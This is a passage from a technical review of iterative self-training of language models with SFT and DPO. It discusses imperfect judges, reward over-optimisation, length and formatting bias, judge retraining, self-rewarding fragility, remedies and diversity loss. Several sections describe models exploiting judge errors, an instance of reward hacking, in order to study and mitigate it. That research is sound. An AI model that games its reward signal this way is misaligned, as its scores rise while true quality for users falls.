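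In this setting, a low beta lets DPO move the model far enough to correct what it learned from bad solutions, but the model also learns the judge's mistakes. A high beta reduces that risk but changes the model too little. Ye and colleagues found that only a narrow range of fairly high values brought any improvement. They also tried three versions of the DPO loss designed for noisy preferences, and none kept improving over the four rounds. Those losses mostly assume that a judge's errors are random, but a small model's errors tend to follow a pattern.

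With a perfect judge, DPO rounds improved the model, and lower beta worked better. Even then, refinement gained more from the same number of comparisons if the original SFT solutions were unreliable. When both the solutions and the judge were reliable, refinement was unnecessary.

Iterative label refinement resembles ordinary SFT rounds, except that when no sample for a problem passes the judge, it keeps the existing answer instead of dropping the problem. Its training data therefore always cover every problem, including the hard ones.

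### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest contrast comes from how answers were judged. DPO rounds gained 16 points in Tu and colleagues' experiment, which used an answer key, but lost almost 2 points between the first and fourth rounds in Ye and colleagues' experiment, which used an unreliable judge. The models and problems also differed, but DPO recovered when Ye and colleagues changed only the judge.

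SFT followed by DPO failed for Pang and colleagues, while alternating rounds did well for Wu and colleagues. The age of the pairs is a more likely reason than the judge, since both groups used answer keys. Pang and colleagues sampled once from the original model and used the same pairs for SFT and then DPO. By the time DPO began, the pairs were off-policy and the model had already trained on the chosen responses. Wu and colleagues sampled again after every SFT stage, so their DPO pairs included mistakes that the updated model still made. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running SFT and then DPO on the same model, once with old pairs and once with new ones.

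Results for SFT depend heavily on which answers it trains on. It helped when the targets were the model's own correct answers, but had little effect or did harm when they were reference answers the model had already seen. The choice among the model's own correct answers also matters. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on medical exam questions and compared ways of choosing one correct solution per question. Compared with randomly chosen solutions, those full of repetitive steps gave lower accuracy after a single SFT round, and those with varied steps gave higher accuracy. They also found that easy questions dominated the training data. With ten samples for each of about 8,300 questions, even the 7-billion-parameter model produced no correct solution for more than 500 of them.

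SFT and DPO rounds can also differ in where they start. Zhong and colleagues follow a common practice in which each SFT round restarts from the base model and each DPO round continues from the latest model, so comparing them tests a change in training method and a change in starting model at once. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, show how much the starting model can matter, although they studied personality traits instead of accuracy. They gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs without filtering for quality.

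When each SFT round restarted from the original model, the trait usually stayed constant or faded. In one test, it lasted for 20 rounds without growing. For DPO, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. When each DPO round continued from the latest model, the trait often grew stronger until it reached an extreme. When each DPO round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly didn't grow, and in the one setting where it did, it stopped growing after the second round.

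Much of the build-up therefore came from continuing from the latest model rather than from DPO itself. The same may be true of Ye and colleagues' result, where refinement retrained the base model every round while the DPO rounds kept what the model had learned from earlier wrong judgements. They report no DPO run that restarted from the base model each round, so it isn't clear how much of refinement's advantage came from replacing DPO with SFT and how much from restarting.

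## Over-optimisation within a round and across rounds

Most judges sometimes reward responses that people wouldn't want. This matters little early in training, because the responses a judge prefers are mostly the better ones. With more training, the model produces more and more responses that the judge overrates, and true quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising. This over-optimisation can happen within a single round of DPO, and repeated rounds give it more time to develop.

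### Training against a learned reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of a response. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

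They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, and these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting each curve to the data. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first and $b$ measures how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and its gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the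 best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Policy size made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

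Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away sooner, much like ending training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors in the judge can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is then an increase in true quality, so quality improves more slowly than the score but never declines. A decline requires errors that get worse as the policy changes, for example because the reward model wasn't trained on responses like the ones the policy now produces.

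### The same rise and fall in DPO

DPO over-optimises too, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of beta and three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO pulls each pair's margin towards a fixed value, while SLiC stops increasing the margin once it reaches a set size. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

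With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. The win rates of the 6.9-billion-parameter models with the loosest constraints peaked after about 25% of one pass over the data. Models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference and over-optimised less. The 1-billion-parameter model had the lowest win rates, moved furthest from the reference at a given beta, and began to over-optimise almost immediately.

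Model size therefore mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because a policy trained with DPO also defines the implicit reward, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning curve to their results, using the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold score and measuring $d$ from the reference model. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows a particular formula.

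A developer couldn't have found the peak in win rate by watching the training statistics, because neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had much relation to win rate. With IPO, ranking accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

Some of the over-optimisation involved response length. In the weaker models, length explained more of the implicit reward. Yet when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss, the win rate still rose and then fell, so length wasn't the only cause.

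### Why DPO doesn't need a reward model to over-optimise

Rafailov and colleagues argue that over-optimisation happens because preference pairs cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses and the DPO loss leaves the rest almost unconstrained. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset has one comparison in which A is preferred to B and another in which B is preferred to A. If the reference model makes A and B equally likely, any policy that also makes them equally likely minimises the loss. Such a policy could split its probability evenly between A and B, but it could also give nearly all its probability to C, which appears in no comparison and may be a terrible answer.

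The example proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training leads to them. To test whether it does, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. They started with SFT on the preferred sequence, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

New samples should help with this problem. If a bad response gains probability, the model will start to write it, and the judge can then reject it. With a fixed dataset, the response may never appear in a pair. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* makes this argument and reports a case that fits it. When a Zephyr-7B model that had already been through DPO trained further on a fixed set of pairs, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 13.4% after one round, then fell to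 5.0% after the second. With the paper's method, DICE, which adds new samples each round, the win rate reached 20.7% after two rounds. Llama-3-8B, however, kept improving slightly on fixed pairs, from 18.2% to 21.0%.

### A method that provably avoids it, under strong assumptions

One way to deal with poorly covered responses is to distrust them. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference data into parts and train a DPO model on each, using a slightly more conservative loss. They then combine the models by taking the lowest probability any of them gives to a response.

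Suppose one such model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The lower probabilities for each are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14 when rescaled to sum to 1. Only one model favoured C, so C ends up with 0.14, less than the two models' average of 0.25. The full method also includes a correction for each prompt, which this example omits.

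The guarantee depends on how well the data cover a comparison policy $\pi^*$, which could be any policy one would like to match:

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If A makes up 50% of the responses in the data, B 49% and C 1%, then $C^*$ is 2 for a policy that always answers A and 100 for one that always answers C. Guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the largest such value over all policies, here 100, even if A is the best answer. Barla and colleagues need only the value for the comparison policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their method falls short of it, in reward minus the KL penalty, by at most the order of

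$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R_{\max}}\, |\mathcal{X}|\, |\mathcal{Y}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $R_{\max}$ the highest possible reward, and $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the numbers of possible prompts and responses. The proof assumes that these numbers are finite and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It doesn't require knowing how likely each response was under the models that wrote the data, which earlier guarantees, including the one for an SFT term, did.

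The bound's numerical value is useless for a language model because $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is extremely large. The bound also assumes that the reward behind the preferences is the true one, so it does not account for a biased judge.

The experiments are more encouraging. Barla and colleagues trained several models on UltraFeedback. With ordinary DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. With their method, it rose and then levelled off, provided they used enough models. At its best epoch, the method won 76.1% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral-7B. DPO with an SFT term won 69.7% and 72.4%.

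The DPO runs here peaked after several epochs, but some of Rafailov and colleagues' runs peaked within a quarter of an epoch. A number of epochs that is safe in one setup may therefore not be safe in another.

The method combines several models whenever it generates a response, rather than producing a single trained model. Its main drawback for self-training is that the next round has no checkpoint to start from. Barla and colleagues recommend the method for the last stage of training.

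### A fixed judge over several rounds

A fixed judge makes the same kind of mistake in every round, and each round builds on the last. In the idealised calculation, repeated DPO rounds turned a small difference in scores into a very large difference in likelihood. The same happens if a response scores slightly higher because it is longer.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of growth over three DPO rounds on OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with a fixed 34-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. By the third round, the model's average response on AlpacaEval 2 was 5,600 characters long, compared with 1,376 before training and about 2,000 for GPT-4. The longer answers included meaningless repetition.

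They also tried a version that penalises length from the second round on. It adds $\alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the DPO margin, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ was 0.02. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, this adds 2 to the margin, and the pair's starting weight drops from 0.5 to 0.12. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88, so pairs that favour the shorter response have more influence. Average length stayed close to 2,000 characters in all three rounds.

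| | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% |
| Three DPO rounds | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% |
| Three rounds with length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% |

Without the length penalty, the raw win rate after three rounds was 12 points higher than the length-adjusted one, so some of the apparent gain came from length, but most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 remained after the adjustment. On Arena-Hard, three rounds did worse than ordinary DPO, with or without the penalty. Accuracy on grade-school maths also fell, from 72.0% before training to 65.8% after three rounds with the penalty, even though the reward model's scores had been rising.

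Liu and colleagues attribute the growth in length to better answers tending to be longer. *AIPO* (2024), which found serious length growth in DPO rounds on self-generated pairs, suggests another cause. Samples from one model resemble each other, so they are hard for a reward model to rank. Because the responses differ little in other ways, a slight bias towards longer ones could decide many of the pairs.

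Length is the easiest bias to measure, but not the only one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 responses before and after one round of DPO on a reward model's labels. The responses after training were longer and had more bold text and more paragraphs, sometimes more than the answer needed.

A model can train against a fixed judge without over-optimising, at least over a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B by reinforcement learning, rather than DPO, with a fixed judge whose scores had been adjusted beforehand to match its actual accuracy on other models' answers. Throughout 100 training steps, the average reward remained 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, so the model hadn't learned to inflate its scores.

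### A judge retrained on the policy's outputs

Retraining the judge on new labels can correct its mistakes, because those labels cover the responses the policy now writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers to provide new labels on 1,000 instructions. They retrained a much smaller reward model with these labels, then optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it by reinforcement learning.

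Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, though some remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the labelled pairs from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original SFT model each round was reliable, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues didn't test DPO, but keeping old labels should also help in DPO rounds that use a reward model, since the finding concerns how to train that model.

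Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the judge can also make over-optimisation worse. The policy's outputs become the judge's training data, so a policy update changes both the current scores and the judge that will give the next ones. Ordinary training ignores the second effect and moves the policy towards responses the judge overrates, which then dominate the data used to retrain the judge. They call the result alignment collapse, in which the policy keeps exploiting the judge's errors and retraining reinforces them.

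Their theory treats the policy's true objective as the score the judge will give after it has adapted to the policy's outputs. Differentiating this objective shows that the policy should maximise a corrected reward,

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\rangle$$

The vector $I(x,y)$ is the change in the judge's parameters from giving response $y$ slightly more weight in its training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in parameter space that most increases the average score of the policy's responses. For a judge trained to predict true quality $U$ with a squared-error loss, a simpler version of the correction is

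$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla r(x,y) \rVert^2$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the judge's parameters. An overrated response has $r$ above $U$, so the correction lowers its score, and an underrated response gains.

True quality is usually unknown, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the correction from the last change in the judge's scores. If response A scored 2.6 before retraining and scores 2.0 now, the judge had probably overrated it. If response B's score rose from 1.8 to 1.9, the judge had probably underrated it. Adding each change to the current score gives 1.4 for A and 2.0 for B, so training would use B, even though A's uncorrected score is higher.

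An experiment tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step the model wrote eight responses to a prompt, the judge picked one, and the model trained on it by SFT. A separate, frozen language model supplied the labels for retraining the judge. Afterwards, a different model compared the resulting policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The policy trained with a correction based on the frozen model's labels beat the ordinary one 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The correction estimated from score changes gave a much smaller advantage, 242 to 201 with 374 ties.

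These comparisons show that the corrections helped, but not that ordinary training left the model worse than when it started. The judge in this experiment could also adapt very little, because only its last layer was trainable. In smaller simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was most likely when the judge was too simple to represent true quality, and that a larger judge often did much better. That may be why over-optimisation shrank for Wolf and colleagues, who retrained their judges more fully and on pooled data.

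The experiment used SFT on selected responses, so the theory's relevance to DPO is an inference. DPO rounds have the same loop if the judge is retrained on the policy's responses. A developer could apply the correction to the scores before choosing the best and worst sample for each pair, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test this. The correction is zero if the judge is fixed. The derivation doesn't apply directly to a model that judges itself, because it assumes that policy and judge have separate parameters.

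### A model that judges itself

When the same model is both policy and judge, every update changes both. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such a judge must be initially. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions for three rounds, following the Self-Rewarding method, and used GPT-5 to assess both the answers and the model's judgements. At the start, GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the answers as good, and the model's judgements agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. To vary this agreement, they reversed some of the correct judgements.

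| Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Change in good answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (nothing reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

A fairly small drop in accuracy turned improvement into decline. The threshold isn't general, since it shifted when they repeated the test on Llama-3.2-3B.

Repeating the same training with a frozen judge showed how much of the damage came from the judge changing. Both versions shared the first update. With starting agreement at 72.1%, the share of good answers then fell by another 12.8 points when the model judged itself, but by only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. With starting agreement at 17.0%, the further falls were 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. So the original errors did most of their later damage by making the judge worse.

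A frozen judge is not always safe, however. Zhu and colleagues reversed judgements at random, which gives the policy no consistent feature to exploit. A steady preference for length gives it one, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment this preference had a large effect even though the judge never changed.

DICE's performance declined in the last round of a three-round test without any added errors. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in the first two rounds, then dropped from 20.7% to 14.0% for Zephyr and from 27.6% to 20.6% for Llama-3. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* also reports a decline for Llama-3 when the model scored responses by following written instructions. All these runs reused the same prompts in every round, so the judge may not have been the only cause of the declines.

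### Are SFT rounds safer?

SFT avoids one of DPO's problems because its loss doesn't reward moving probability from the training responses to untested ones. But an SFT round still trains on any responses the judge accepts by mistake.

How those mistakes develop depends on the filter. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted, and 30% are rejected. An exact SFT round removes the rejected answers, leaving 86% correct and 14% wrong. Further rounds with the same judge change nothing, because it accepts all the remaining answers. The ratio of wrongly accepted to correct answers stays the same throughout.

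A filter that keeps only the highest-scoring sample has no such stopping point. With best-of-eight filtering, exact training produces a model whose ordinary responses are like the best of eight from the original. The best of eight responses from that model is like the best of 64 from the original, and three rounds amount to the best of 512. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows from 1.2 after one round to 5.2 after three. According to Gao and colleagues' curve, enough of these rounds will take the model past the peak. In their experiments, best-of-n also reached a lower maximum gold score than reinforcement learning did.

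The same distinction holds for exact DPO rounds. Errors can build up when answers get graded scores, but not when all accepted answers get the same score. In theory, then, the kind of judgement matters more than whether the update is SFT or DPO.

The experimental evidence is more limited. Gauthier and colleagues ran SFT on the judge's picks, and correcting for overrated responses improved the result, which suggests that the judge's errors were affecting SFT too. By contrast, Ye and colleagues' SFT-based refinement did better than DPO rounds with an unreliable judge, but the refinement restarted from the base model every round and the DPO runs did not. A fair test would run SFT and DPO rounds from the same starting points against the same imperfect reward model, and measure true quality after each round.

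### How well the remedies work

Better labels are the remedy with the clearest support. When Zhu and colleagues corrected some of the self-judging model's mistakes, the share of good answers reached 95.6% after three rounds, compared with 92.2% without corrections. Labelling against an answer key goes further by removing any bias toward length or formatting, but it still rewards faulty working that ends in the right answer.

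Wolf and colleagues found that, where no answer key exists, collecting fresh labels on the latest responses reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. DICE instead mixes old preference pairs into each round, which requires less labelling, but the benefit was small. Zephyr did best when half its data came from the old pairs, which raised its win rate from 18.9% to 20.7%. Llama-3 did best with a tenth, which raised its win rate from 26.9% to 27.6%.

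Correcting a known bias works if the correction is the right size, though it leaves in place any biases that nobody has thought to measure. In DICE's first round with Zephyr, the length penalty cut the average response from 2,570 to 2,109 characters and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty cut the average to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4%.

**Early stopping** helps only if the developer has a good signal for when to stop. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one, which agrees with Rafailov and colleagues' finding about the training loss. The signal has to be the quality of new responses, assessed by something other than the judge used for training. Across rounds, early stopping means keeping earlier models and being ready to go back to one. DICE's second-round models, for example,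 were better than its third-round models.

**Consistency checks** remove judgements that the judge can't reproduce. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) had a judge assess each pair twice and kept the 307 of 382 pairs on which the two judgements agreed. DPO on 89 of these pairs improved a small Qwen3 model, which won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons and tied 4. The paper had no run without the check, so the check's contribution is unknown. Consistency checks also can't detect errors that a judge makes consistently. CREAM, a version of Self-Rewarding that gives less weight to pairs whose ranking changes between rounds, also collapsed in Zhu and colleagues' tests when they chose or altered the prompts to mislead the judge.

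**Merging models from different rounds** helps with random label errors, up to a point. Fu and Xue's merged reference model raised the final win rate when 10% of the labels were wrong. They also tried much higher error rates. The table shows win rates against the SFT model.

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
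| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With 30% of the labels swapped, merging turned a late decline into a gain. At 50%, the labels carry no information, and merging did little more than keep the model at its starting level. At 70%, merging slowed the damage. Random swaps are probably the easiest case for merging, because their effects differ between rounds and partly average out. A fixed judge's bias towards longer responses would push every round's model in the same direction, and averaging those models would preserve the bias.

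## Loss of output diversity

Self-training can narrow the range of a model's answers even when the judge makes no mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, diversity fell whether the rounds used SFT, DPO or alternated between the two. This may not matter much for a maths problem with one right answer, but people who ask for a story or a list of ideas usually want variety. Self-training also depends on variety, because each round can train the model only on answers that its latest version still writes.

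### How to measure diversity

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt and compared them in four ways.

- They counted distinct word sequences, from one to five tokens long, and divided by the number expected by chance, so that long responses don't seem varied just because they are long.
- For embedding distance, a separate model turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 when all the responses mean the same.
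- The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct responses. It is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of responses. If 16 responses form two unrelated groups of eight identical texts, the score is 2. If the groups have 12 and 4 members, it is 1.75.
- A classifier judged whether the responses imply or contradict one another.

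Measures of diversity can disagree. On creative writing prompts, one model's wording became more varied after training (its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its stories became more similar (their embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

Pass@k measures diversity less directly, because it also depends on accuracy. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that self-improvement raised pass@k for small $k$ and slightly lowered it for large $k$, a sign of narrowing. But pass@k can miss large changes in diversity. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, GRPO and training on the model's own correct answers moved diversity in opposite directions, yet their pass@8 and pass@32 results overlapped heavily.

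A fall in diversity can also be an improvement. In the idealised calculation, a model gave two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a wrong one, C, with a probability of 0.3. If we treat the three as completely unlike each other, the effective number of answers is 2.8. An exact SFT round removes C and lowers this number to 1.8. The effective number of correct answers is 1.8 both before and after the round, because the ratio of A to B stays constant, so all the lost diversity came from errors. To find out whether a model has lost useful variety, one has to measure the diversity of its correct answers separately.

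### Three training lines of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They compared 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, maths, code and creative writing.

The Think and Instruct lines both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT stage used 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without step-by-step reasoning. A third line, RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

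| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's 38% loss after SFT is also relative to the base model, so SFT on the broader data made the narrowed model more varied. On a typical task, it recovered 40% of the diversity that Think's SFT had removed.

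Instruct's outputs were more diverse than Think's before DPO, so DPO had more diversity to remove. On news summaries from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, it cut Instruct's embedding distance from 0.223 to 0.075, but Think's only from 0.083 to 0.059. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on Think because its chosen and rejected responses were already so alike.

Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct responses only, to separate errors from useful variety. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. On maths, 57–64% remained, and on the programming benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval, 38% and less than 10%. The HumanEval figure may be too low, because general-purpose embeddings can miss differences between programs. When they compared the structure of correct programs instead, they found Think's solutions more uniform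 than the base model's, although their figures for the two models come from different benchmarks.

The loss of diversity reduced the benefit of sampling several answers. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4 points. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but the less diverse model also gained less when two models had similar accuracy. On algebra problems, two models each solved about 49% with one attempt. The one with twice as much diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from taking the most common answer, and the other gained 7.

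Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, to see whether the reasoning format was limiting diversity. They report that this didn't restore diversity on any task, but in their own results for summarisation on CNN/DailyMail, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220, not far below the base model's 0.279. Quality also fell sharply, so the extra variety may have come from worse summaries.

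The two lines show that the effect of SFT or DPO on diversity depends on the training data and on how much diversity earlier stages removed. They can't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct also had a different starting point. An earlier study by the same group, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), comes closer to doing so. It trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise and measured embedding diversity on news articles. SFT on Reddit summaries gave a score of 0.46, which DPO lowered to 0.24. SFT on news summaries gave 0.30 and SFT on model-written summaries gave 0.07, and DPO changed neither score.

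All of these are single training stages, mostly on text from other models or people. In self-training, the model generates its own SFT data, so the source is narrower than even Think's two teachers.

### How repeated sampling loses rare answers

A model can be trained on its own answers without losing output diversity. In SFT on unfiltered samples, the training updates cancel out on average. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested this over four rounds. Under ordinary settings, the model's average entropy on its own answers, a measure of its uncertainty while writing them, fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117. With two changes to the procedure, it barely moved, from 0.292 before the first round to 0.296 in the fourth.

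One change was to make a single pass over the data instead of two, and the other was to sample from the model's full distribution. The ordinary loop used top-p sampling at 0.95, which adds tokens in order of likelihood until their probabilities reach 95% and excludes the rest. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, the first two are enough and the third never appears. Training on such samples pushes the third token's probability towards zero. The sampler also removed a larger share of the model's entropy as the model's distribution narrowed, keeping 81% at the start and 64% after five rounds.

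Exact sampling still loses rare answers when the number of samples is small. An answer with probability 0.01 will be missing from 50 samples about 60% of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. When it does appear, it makes up 2.5% of the samples on average, so its expected share is still 1%. But an exact round can't bring back an answer that has disappeared, so after enough rounds only one answer would be left, even if the judge accepted them all equally.

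Overall diversity falls more slowly than rare answers disappear. If each round exactly copies $N$ accepted samples, the chance that two new responses differ is multiplied by $1 - 1/N$ on average. With 50 accepted samples, this chance falls by 2% per round and about 10% over five rounds. With five accepted samples, as in the egg problem, it falls by 20% per round and 67% over five rounds. Real models don't copy one problem's samples so exactly, and they may relearn a missing method from another problem where it still appears.

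DPO can lose the same rare correct answers. If an answer appears in no preference pair, DPO does not directly raise its probability, and the squeezing effect may lower it.

### Retraining on selected outputs

A judge with graded scores narrows the model even with unlimited samples. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which the model writes $K$ outputs, a user picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The chance of picking an output is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, so this extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to $K$. When $K$ is very large, an exact round gives

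$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)\, e^{r(y)}$$

where $p_t$ is the model's distribution in round $t$. This is the same update as an exact DPO round with beta at 1 and the reference reset, although the loop uses only SFT and never sees a rejected output. As before, $t$ rounds are equivalent to one with beta at $1/t$.

For any $K$ of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least

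$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward available. The loop therefore keeps improving until every remaining output has the same reward. In the limit, only the highest-scoring outputs survive, in their original proportions. Even a slightly lower score is enough to eliminate an answer eventually.

Mixing in data from a fixed source changes the outcome. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write story A, which has a reward of 1, and story B, which has a reward of 0.8. The table gives A's probability when the model trains only on selected outputs, and when half of each round's data comes from the fixed source, which contains both stories equally often. $K$ is very large in both cases.

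| Round | Selected outputs only | Half from the fixed source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 10 | 88% | 55% |
| 20 | 98% | 55% |

In the mixed case, B can't disappear, because the fixed source alone keeps it at 25% or more. But the source also stops the model from moving far towards the preferred story, so if A really were better, most of the possible gain would be lost. The source could be human writing, but under the theory it could also be saved samples from the original model.

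Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the source in total. Suppose users pick one output from every $K$, and let $\lambda$ be the ratio of selected to fixed data. If $\lambda$ is below $1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the source never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$. This condition is demanding, since with $K=4$ selected outputs must make up less than a quarter of the data.

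They tested the theory on images from ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, using a classifier's confidence as the reward. This reward isn't designed to favour any class, but the mix of classes became increasingly uneven over ten rounds, presumably because some classes are easier to classify. When two thirds of the data were real images, the mix stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose.

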